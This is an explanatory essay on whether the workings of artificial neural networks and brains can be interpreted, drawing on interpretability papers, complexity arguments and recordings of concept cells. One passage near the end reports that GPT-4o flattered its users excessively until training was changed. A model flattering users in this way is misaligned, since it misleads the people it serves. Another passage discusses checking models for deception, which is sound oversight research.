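# Can the representations of neural networks, artificial and biological, be readily interpreted?

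## What would it mean to interpret a neural network?

A neural network is a system in which many simple units pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. The brain is a biological example, with cells as its units. An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on the brain, and its units are numbers computed from other numbers. Today's language models and image classifiers are built on such networks. Their designers choose an architecture and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the rules that the network follows. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the internal components that produce a behaviour, much as neuroscience does with animals.

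Researchers disagree about how far this work can go, and some of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Interpreting a network can mean finding out what one unit responds to, or it can mean being able to guarantee that the system will never do a certain thing, which is a far larger achievement.

### From inputs to activations

An artificial network processes its input in layers. Each unit, also called a neuron, takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight set during training, and adds up the results along with a constant. It then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation on that input.

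Take a layer of two units, A and B, that receives two numbers, x and y. A has the weights +1 and −1, B has −1 and +1, and the constants are zero:

A = max(0, x − y)
B = max(0, y − x)

On the input (5, 3), A's sum is 2 and stays 2, while B's sum is −2 and becomes 0. On (3, 7), A outputs 0 and B outputs 4. If a final unit adds A and B, the network outputs 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it computes the distance between the two input numbers.

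Large models contain the same arithmetic. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has two main building blocks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write one of them as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the list of incoming activations, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants and σ is the nonlinear function. The other block, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Both blocks add their results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

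A researcher with a copy of the model can inspect all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens it to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. In the two-unit network, for example, someone has to notice that the weights compute a distance. That person can then predict the output for (1000, 1) without running the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach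 some other practical goal such as controlling it.

Yarkoni, in *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, objects to the "mysterian" view that people know little about what biological or artificial networks learn. Yarkoni argues that those who express this view often know an enormous amount about their systems, and would do better to study architectures and algorithms than to ask what information a network contains. Yarkoni fairly describes what researchers know about design and training, but leaves open what a particular network has learned from its data, which is the question in dispute.

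### Representations, features, directions and circuits

A representation is a pattern of activations by which a network carries information about its input or its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for a pattern to represent a property. First, the pattern must correlate with the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the input. If an experimenter inserts the pattern when the input lacks the property, the network should tend to act as if the property were there.

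A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical edge or the past tense. Many papers also use the word for whatever in the network represents that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' distinction between content (what is represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge) and vehicle (whatever in the network represents it), because which contents a model has learned is a separate question from where in the network they are represented.

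The vehicle can also be a direction across several units. If a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in space, a direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the units, and each input has a position along it. In the small network, weighting A by +1 and B by −1 gives 2 on the input (5, 3) and −4 on (3, 7). The result is the signed difference x − y, which neither unit represents alone. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation in some settings, but with too many counterexamples to be a general law.

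A circuit is a set of units or features, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The two-unit network, for example, is a circuit that computes distance.

### Local and distributed codes

Whether units can have simple meanings depends on how a network encodes things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if it gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

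Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two different arrangements, composition and superposition, and illustrates them with coloured shapes, an example from earlier work in neuroscience. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code needs sixteen units, one for "red circle", one for "red square" and so on. A compositional code needs eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a red circle switches on one of each. Every unit still has a plain meaning. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns. But each unit is on for eight objects that may have nothing in common, so a reader needs the entire pattern and a codebook to identify the object. Composition makes a network easier to interpret because a few parts account for many combinations, while superposition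 makes it harder because unrelated things share units.

Hinton and colleagues still saw a reason to use distributed codes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same weight changes also make it more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. A local code needs extra machinery to generalize this way. But distributed codes are harder to interpret, because each weight helps to store many patterns and no memory has a single location. Local codes can also mislead. Hinton and colleagues warned that people who build a network by hand and name every unit may think they understand it when its behavior depends on the interactions among all the units.

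### What the basic tools can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. In the two-unit network, a probe with the weights +1 and −1 always identifies which of the two inputs is larger, but the output is the same either way.

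Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, produced the same situation in real models. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was within two percentage points of the result for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors, since accuracy was only 60 to 63% in models that started from random ones. A probe may also memorise its own training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this problem and the tasks researchers use to check for it, called control tasks, which can be solved only by memorising.

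Ablation removes or fixes part of a network to see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to information, deleting a property from a representation and measuring the effect on the model's main task. A drop in performance is evidence that the behaviour depends on what was ablated, at least on the inputs tried. (Deleting A from the small network ruins its answer on (5, 3) but doesn't change its answer on (3, 7).) The drop is weaker evidence about what the ablated part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion of the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream.

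It is just as easy to make the opposite error and underestimate a part's importance. Ablating it may do little harm because other parts make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concerns components that act as backups for a known circuit in the language model GPT-2. Measuring one component at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part, so the method first removes the main components and then looks for others whose removal now matters more.

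An activation edit replaces an activation with a different value, often one recorded on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from the same phrase about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry the difference between the two prompts. This experiment can't be used to learn about anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A successful edit also doesn't show that the information is only in the edited activations. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but that the model may also encode refusal in other ways.

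### What counts as an explanation

Philosophers of science discussed mechanistic explanation long before anyone applied the idea to language models. Williams and colleagues summarise such an explanation as one that identifies the parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, and so indicates how one might change that phenomenon. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation must concern the model itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that are really in the model, give a causal chain without gaps, and be open to refutation.

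They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, someone might explain the two-unit network by saying that it finds the larger number, finds the smaller, and subtracts. This explanation predicts every output correctly, but it is false because no unit holds the larger or smaller number.

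The two papers disagree about whether there is one right account to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to recover. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts; biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is the real one. In practice they disagree less than it sounds, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, and on how much precision the reader wants. They also acknowledge that the whole enterprise assumes people can understand most of what matters in how such a system behaves. They call this assumption explanatory optimism and offer it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true.

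### Four standards

If purpose and precision matter this much, a bare "yes" or "no" to the question whether networks are interpretable has little content. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) already distinguished transparency of the whole model, of its individual components and of the training algorithm. The present dispute turns on a slightly different set of standards:

- A label for each part: a correct statement of what each unit or feature responds to or promotes.
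- A causal account of one behaviour: the parts that produce it and how they do so, with interventions to back the account up.
- A short description of the whole network: one much briefer than the weights, from which the network's performance could be recovered.
- Grounds for ruling a behaviour out: reason to believe that the network will not do a certain thing on any input, including those nobody has tried.

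The two-unit network meets all four criteria. Unit A computes how far x exceeds y, and unit B computes how far y exceeds x. For the input (5, 3), the output comes through A. The network as a whole computes the distance between x and y, and its output can never be negative because it is the sum of A and B, neither of which can be negative.

In real models, a label can accurately describe the words that a part of the network promotes or suppresses, yet be a poor guide to how that part affects the model's answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four open language models as they judged statements true or false. They used only the weights to label parts of each model by the words those parts promote or suppress, then selected the parts labelled with words for truth or falsity. When they edited the activations, a single unit in the Llama model, and a pair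 in each of the other three, accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Other parts with equally readable labels had no effect or pushed against the correct answer. Of 81 labelled parts downstream of the main units, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which shifted towards supporting the verdict as the researchers weakened the main units' signal.

The interventions causally account for a little over half of the effect in one task. They reveal almost nothing about how the same four models translate or write code, so a short description of a whole model is still far off. Even a good short description would not justify ruling out any behaviour. Suppose the distance network had a third unit, active only when x exceeds a million, which subtracts ten times the excess from the output. "It computes a distance" would still be true for every input below a million, but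 anyone who concluded from it that the output is never negative would be wrong. Testing would reveal the error only if someone tried a large enough input. Barez and colleagues therefore say that verifying the absence of a capability requires mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

Some researchers think that networks can already be largely understood one unit at a time. Others expect to understand them once they are decomposed into the right parts. This fits the belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) places at the core of mechanistic interpretability. A third group holds that any system able to cope with a complicated world must itself be too complicated to summarise, and that this is why both brains and artificial networks resist interpretation.

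## Must a capable system be too complicated to summarise?

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue from this contrast that people can hope to understand how such systems learn, but perhaps not what they have learned. Lillicrap works on machine learning and Kording on neuroscience, and their argument covers brains as well as artificial networks. It has five steps:

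1. Meaningful understanding of a system requires a compact description of it.
2. A system that performs well in a complicated world needs a great deal of information about that world, and most of this information is incompressible.
3. Capable trained networks therefore resist compact description.
4. Brains also learn from the world, so their connections and representations resist it too.
5. The architecture, the learning rule and the objective are compact, so these are what people can hope to understand. The counterparts in a brain are its anatomy, its development and the rules by which its connections change.

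Lillicrap and Kording hedge several of these steps. They write that compactness has been necessary "at least so far", and that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. But their argument is not only about the limits of current tools, because better probes and ablations will not find a summary if none exists.

### Games, photographs and balloons

A researcher can always explain a network's output by listing every multiplication and addition that led to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output on this input. It is complete and correct, but hardly anyone would learn anything from it. A useful explanation has to be more compact, and how much it can leave out seems to depend on the task.

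Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. They put the number of possible Go games above 10^(10⁴⁸), and the number of reasonably likely ones at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. Knowledge that ruled out half of the likely games would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. They also describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small set of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of instructional books have long tried to summarise the game, largely without success.

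The heavy tail is better evidence than the number of games. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, one short calculation on the heap sizes identifies the winning moves however many heaps there are, so a simple strategy can be enough even when the number of possible games is huge. Even Go has a short perfect strategy, which is to follow every continuation to the end and choose the best. A program for this would need only a few lines, but it would never finish running. Lillicrap and Kording's claim is about judging a position at a glance, as a trained network does, and part of what a Go network stores may be a substitute for calculation that nobody has time to do.

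Their evidence from photographs comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network sorts natural images into categories. Engineers can often train a small network to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. According to Lillicrap and Kording, ImageNet networks do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, with one possible exception. Since the original networks had millions of parameters, most of their weights were not irreducible knowledge about the world. But 100,000 parameters is still far from a summary, and Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand even the compressed networks in any meaningful sense.

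Lillicrap and Kording argue that the remainder is so large because the world is full of peculiarities. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. Presumably nobody is born knowing this, and no general principle implies it. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that matches people in all of this should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only labels pictures.

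They expect good short models where the world is simple, as with the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. Nuclear physics may be another such domain. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce nuclear data and found low-dimensional representations that matched concepts physicists already used. This fits the argument, because physics, unlike balloons, has laws. The networks themselves were high-dimensional, so the number of weights can greatly overstate the complexity of what a network has learned, and is not enough to show that the network is incompressible.

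### Brains, genes and gases

Brains change their connections throughout life, which lets them perform new tasks, so Lillicrap and Kording see no reason why a brain's learned connections should be easier to describe than an artificial network's learned weights. They allow that brains might be easier to describe if they have some property that artificial networks lack, such as strong modularity or a lot of noise.

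Lillicrap and Kording are more hopeful about compactly describing what a brain starts with. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of it is redundant, and it acts through some 20,000 genes, most of which are not specific to the brain. The upper limit shows little by itself. If people stored a kilobyte about each of 30,000 categories, the total would be 30 megabytes, which would fit into the genome 25 times over, but at a megabyte each it would be 30 gigabytes, which would not fit. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that megabytes per category are possible but commit themselves only to "more than a few bytes". The case for a compact innate part therefore depends on how redundant the genome is, and they admit that nobody knows how much information the non-coding DNA contributes.

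Many neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain's activity that leaves out individual cells and still predicts what the brain will do. The usual precedent is gases. Nobody can list the states of all the atoms in a room, but temperature and pressure are enough for accurate prediction and control. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy, partly because gas atoms are identical and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to the animal's birth. They also argue that a compact model cannot work in a domain that nobody can describe compactly, because it would not contain enough information.

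The difference between atoms and cells rules out simple averaging, but not every higher-level description. The memory cells of a computer also hold different contents for a long time, yet programmers describe them well as variables and functions. The point about working models is harder to answer, though it depends on what "work" means. For Lillicrap and Kording, a useful intermediate language would let people write code that directly builds a powerful image recogniser or Go player, without training. That is a demanding test, since a physiologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without being able to build one.

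Ierusalem and Senin (2019) criticise the gas analogy in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a direct reply to Lillicrap and Kording. They think temperature and pressure capture so few facts about a gas that a neuroscience modelled on thermodynamics would hardly be worth having. This underrates thermodynamics, which engineers use to design engines, but a neuroscientist would indeed learn little from a few averages about how someone recognises a balloon.

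### What Legg's theorem proves

Some people who expect powerful AI to be unreadable also appeal to a theorem from Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg studied programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. Such a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg measured the Kolmogorov complexity of both sequences and predictors, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. He proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant.

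The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor does not guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses a repeat of the last symbol, the sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0, and continuing this way gives 101010…, a simple pattern that the predictor gets wrong at every step. A program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much less than n.

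The result is sound, but it is weak evidence that trained networks are illegible. One reason is that it concerns learning every sequence up to a given complexity, whereas a network only has to handle data from one world. Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For instance, if a million random digits are followed by endless zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

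The individual sequences that do require complex predictors are also very strange. Legg proves that if a program can write the first n symbols of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n, then one fixed, short predictor can learn that sequence. This predictor runs every program of length up to n, so it would be far too slow to use. But given unlimited time, a short predictor is enough for any sequence that anyone could compute in practice. Real systems have to answer quickly, and they may plausibly need stored knowledge to do so, as in Go, but the theorem does not establish this.

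The theorem also does not fit the use people make of it. Legg's predictor is the program that does the learning. It takes the whole past sequence as input, and what it extracts from that input does not count towards its complexity. The equivalent in modern AI is the training code, which Lillicrap and Kording consider compact. The part they consider incompressible is the information that training extracts from data. So the theorem limits what a short learning rule can master, but does not settle whether people can interpret what such a rule has learned.

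Legg concluded that very general predictors will be hard to analyse mathematically, so their development must at some point become mainly experimental. A further theorem shows that every consistent and sufficiently rich formal system has a limit, which Legg puts in the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices. When n is above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a given predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n. Proving such near-universal competence is much harder than finding out why a particular network gave a particular answer.

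### Terabytes and paragraphs

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, apply the argument from complexity to today's large models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far simpler and more efficient instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

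They add that compression loses the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where something goes wrong. People have the same difficulty explaining themselves. A driver often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small and mostly unconscious factors played a part.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, reaches a similar view from research on how people use software. Studies have found that explanations with too much information overwhelm users and so fail to explain. If the length of an explanation is limited and models keep growing, each explanation has to leave out a larger share of what happened inside the model. Pictures can convey more than words, but using them only raises the limit somewhat.

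A kilobyte is an odd target, however, because nobody understands an operating system or the human liver by keeping all of it in short-term memory. And a short description does not always yield an efficient program. The perfect strategy for Go is easy to define, but computing it would take far too long. Hinton's remark is more convincing, because a simple rule for spotting pedestrians would have been short and fast. But it applies to rules that could replace the network. An explanation of why the network detected a pedestrian in one photograph may need only a few details of that photograph and the parts of the network that responded to them.

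Hendrycks and Hiscott still think models can be described, but recommend that AI researchers start from higher-level properties, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing molecules. Their preferred method, representation engineering, reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report having used it to make models more honest and more robust to attacks. Lillicrap and Kording, by contrast, expect the comparison with gases to fail for complicated tasks. Representation engineering is also a form of compression, so it can miss edge cases too. Hendrycks and Hiscott give a reason to doubt explanations built up from single neurons and circuits, but they also give examples of higher-level descriptions that are useful despite being incomplete.

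### Long is not the same as illegible

The telephone directory of a large city is close to incompressible, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can use it. No principle links one subscriber's number to the next, so any much shorter version would lose numbers. Conversely, a small system can be unreadable. At four bytes each, the 100,000 parameters of a distilled ImageNet network take up 400 kilobytes, roughly the text of a novel. People can read a novel of that length, but they can't read the network, because no single parameter means anything without the others.

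Ierusalem and Senin make the same point with a different comparison. People would understand 10,000 lines of code better than a model with 1,000 weights, because a programmer can work out what a mistake in a line of code will do but often can't do this for a mistake in the design of a deep network. They use compactness only to choose between descriptions that are otherwise equally good. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) likewise lists size as one source of difficulty, alongside the type of representation a model uses and the complexity of the interactions between its features.

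Software engineers routinely work with descriptions that are long but readable. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a trained network to a compiled program, which a machine can run but people find hard to read. Compiled operating systems are also enormous, yet engineers often manage to reverse engineer them. A program has too many possible inputs to examine its response to each one, so engineers divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents, after which the instructions begin to make sense. Olah hopes to do the same with a network's activations, but warns against expecting the resulting explanation to be short.

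In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, Ruthenis (2025) wants to build a separate, readable model of the world, and explains how people can understand complicated things despite their small working memory. They break a thing into parts, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts, as biologists do with cells, tissues and organs. Each step is simple for someone who has taken the previous ones. Ruthenis infers that the world itself must have a structure that permits this. That inference may be too quick, since people may have studied only the parts of the world that divide up neatly.

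Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons may well be incompressible, but each is in plain English, so a list of millions of them would be tedious to read but not hard to understand. If a network stored its knowledge like this, a reader could look up the entry for balloons, and interpreting the network would only take labour. Sarkar calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million images at 30 seconds each. Large organisations finish bigger projects than that, though Sarkar offers the figure as a sign that nobody can know such datasets fully.

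Networks may not store their knowledge in this way. Lillicrap and Kording describe it as a distributed pattern of weight changes, and where unrelated facts share weights, there is no separate entry for balloons to look up. Olah agrees that much depends on this and considers it essential to divide activations into pieces that people can understand independently. Researchers have to look inside networks to find out whether such pieces exist, because they can't infer it from the amount of information in the world.

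### What an incomplete account is good for

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, so an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would have the same complexity as the model. A model's shortest program may be much shorter than its file of weights. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region of inputs.

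Everyday explanations are local in this way. Sarkar points out that "the bus did not come" is a satisfactory answer from an employee who arrives late, although it leaves out nearly everything that happened in the employee's head. It works because the question is implicitly why the employee is late today when they are usually on time, and the missing bus explains the difference. This is one reason Sarkar thinks explanations can fail to keep up with complexity without disaster. Another is that most uses of technology are mundane, and people happily rely on tools they cannot explain. That is less reassuring where a rare failure would be serious.

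Vaintrob concedes in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* that a complete account of an AI system down to its neurons is neither likely nor desirable. But engineers can analyse a bridge without tracking vibrations in the crystals of its steel, because the small-scale detail affects the large scale only through a few quantities such as strain and heat. If the small-scale detail of a network affects its behaviour in a similarly limited way, an overseer might explain each word a model produces by a handful of higher-level behaviours and check whether deception is among them. Vaintrob considers this plausible but gives it less than even odds. Its plausibility is enough to show that complexity does not by itself make interpretation hopeless, but it is not evidence that networks actually work this way.

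In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that interpretation cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense. Potts argues that neural networks, as closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists do not seem discouraged by their harder task. Potts accepts that current methods may be inadequate and takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

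The observation about closed systems does not fully answer the argument. Lillicrap and Kording agree that researchers have complete access to a network and can run any experiment on it, which they think makes networks far easier to understand than brains. But they worry that even complete access doesn't produce a summary. And people designed the training procedure, not the network it produced. The comparison with biology is more helpful, because biologists have no short description from which a mouse could be reconstructed, yet they know why it needs oxygen and what many of its genes do. If this counts as understanding, then understanding does not require a short description of the whole.

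### Learning rules instead of learned weights

If Lillicrap and Kording are right about trained networks, the next question is whether it is enough to understand how the networks learn. This understanding lets engineers build new systems and predict some effects of changing old ones. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. In a comparison that supports their advice, Sarkar likens explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

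But the same code produces a different network when the data change, so someone who knows only the code can't tell whether a particular network has learned to recognise balloons or to deceive its users. Ierusalem and Senin compare describing a network by its code to describing a brain by its physics, which is accurate but doesn't explain much. More recently, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposed a theory of training, called learning mechanics, to complement mechanistic interpretability. The theory would explain how and why mechanisms form during training, and interpretability would identify them. This division of labour seems better than giving up on interpreting the weights.

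### Which kinds of interpretation are at risk

The argument from complexity is strongest against short descriptions of a whole network. A model that can answer questions about balloons, tax law and Portuguese grammar relies on many facts, and a description that omits them will not reproduce its answers. This is a good reason to expect that general-purpose models have no short description, whatever tools researchers invent.

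Complexity is much less of a problem for labelling individual parts, because a list of labels can be as long as it needs to be. A causal account of one behaviour is also possible if the behaviour depends mainly on a small part of the network. But some behaviours may be like choosing a parking space, which depends on the combined effect of so many weak influences that no short list of causes would be accurate.

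Ruling a behaviour out is harder to assess. Hendrycks and Hiscott's problem applies here, because a summary may leave out the part of the system that contains the exception. But some guarantees need no summary. The two-unit network's output can never be negative, and the same would be true of a sum of a billion ReLU units, whatever they had learned. Researchers have no comparably simple argument that a language model will never deceive anyone. Potts acknowledges that gains in safety have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o model began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions without, as far as the public knows, needing to find a circuit.

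## How far have neuroscientists got in reading brains?

Neuroscientists were trying to read brains decades before anyone trained a large artificial network. They have learned a great many facts about particular cells but have no summary of the whole, which is roughly what we should expect if Lillicrap and Kording are right that brains resist compact description. But they might also lack a summary because their methods are too weak to find one, even where it exists.

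### Cells with a plain meaning

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of cats with a microelectrode, a wire thin enough to pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single cell. They showed the cats circular spots of light and dark, but the cells did not fire. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had spent hours on one cell when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the edge of the slide, which cast a faint line across the retina at a particular angle, rather than to the dot.

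Hubel and Wiesel then tested cells with light and dark bars on a screen, one eye at a time. Most cells responded only to bars that were in a small region of the visual field (the cell's receptive field) and near a certain orientation. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus*, a review of misaligned eyes in children, describes the two main types of cell. The receptive field of a simple cell consists of parallel strips, and the bar has to fall on the right one. A complex cell responds to a bar of its preferred orientation anywhere in its receptive field.

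The physiologist Horace Barlow generalised from findings like these in a 1972 paper that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He held that few cells are active at once at the higher levels of the brain, and that each active cell carries a lot of information. In the extreme version of this idea, a "grandmother cell" would respond to one familiar person and nothing else. If that were true, reading a brain would mostly mean listing what each cell responds to. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the grandmother cell to two neuroscientists of the 1960s, Lettvin and Konorski, and notes that the idea was hard to test for decades.

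### Concept cells

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) found the cells that come closest to this idea. They studied eight people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of the seizures. Fine wires at the electrode tips also picked up spikes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had set off a response, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of what each of those pictures depicted.

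One cell fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but hardly or not at all at the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. A face and a string of letters share no visual pattern, so it is hard to explain this response except by the person they both refer to.

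A recording from a third patient, probably of several neighbouring cells, showed responses to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House. The activity matched this mistake, so it could misrepresent a picture, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say a representation must be able to do.

The researchers separated 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that they could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject. Eight responded to a picture and to the matching name.

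Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not concluding that every concept has its own cell. Some of the cells responded to more than one person or object. A half-hour session can test only a tiny part of what someone can recognise. And if each cell responded to only one thing, researchers with ninety pictures would almost never find a cell that responded to any of them, so finding such cells suggests that each responds to many things. Later reports support their view. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which defends grandmother cells, describes a cell that responded to Oprah Winfrey's pictures, written name and spoken name, but also, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

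In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned the third reason into an estimate. Let *a* be the fraction of all familiar things to which a cell responds. If a cell sees S pictures and responds to s of them, the likelihood of each value of *a* is proportional to

aˢ(1 − a)^(S − s)

If a cell responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value for the fraction of all pictures it responds to is 1%, but 0.5% or 2% would not be surprising. Waydo and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole sessions, including cells that had no response, and applied it to 1,425 recorded signals. They estimated the fraction at between 0.2 and 1%, with a mean of 0.54% under their stricter definition of a response. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion cells, and an adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. At 0.54%,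 about five million cells would respond to Jennifer Aniston, and each would respond to 50 to 150 other things.

These figures are rough. Waydo and colleagues regard them as upper limits, because many cells near an electrode never fire and because the patients mostly saw familiar faces and places. Their model also assumes that all cells are equally selective. It predicts about 16 responding cells in a typical session, but the average was 8, so the cells probably vary a good deal in selectivity. The cells might track which things the patient has seen recently, in which case each could have only one or a few meanings at a time. Even then, millions of cells would respond to each thing. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* therefore describes concept cells as members of assemblies. A face or a name activates part of an assembly, which then activates the rest.

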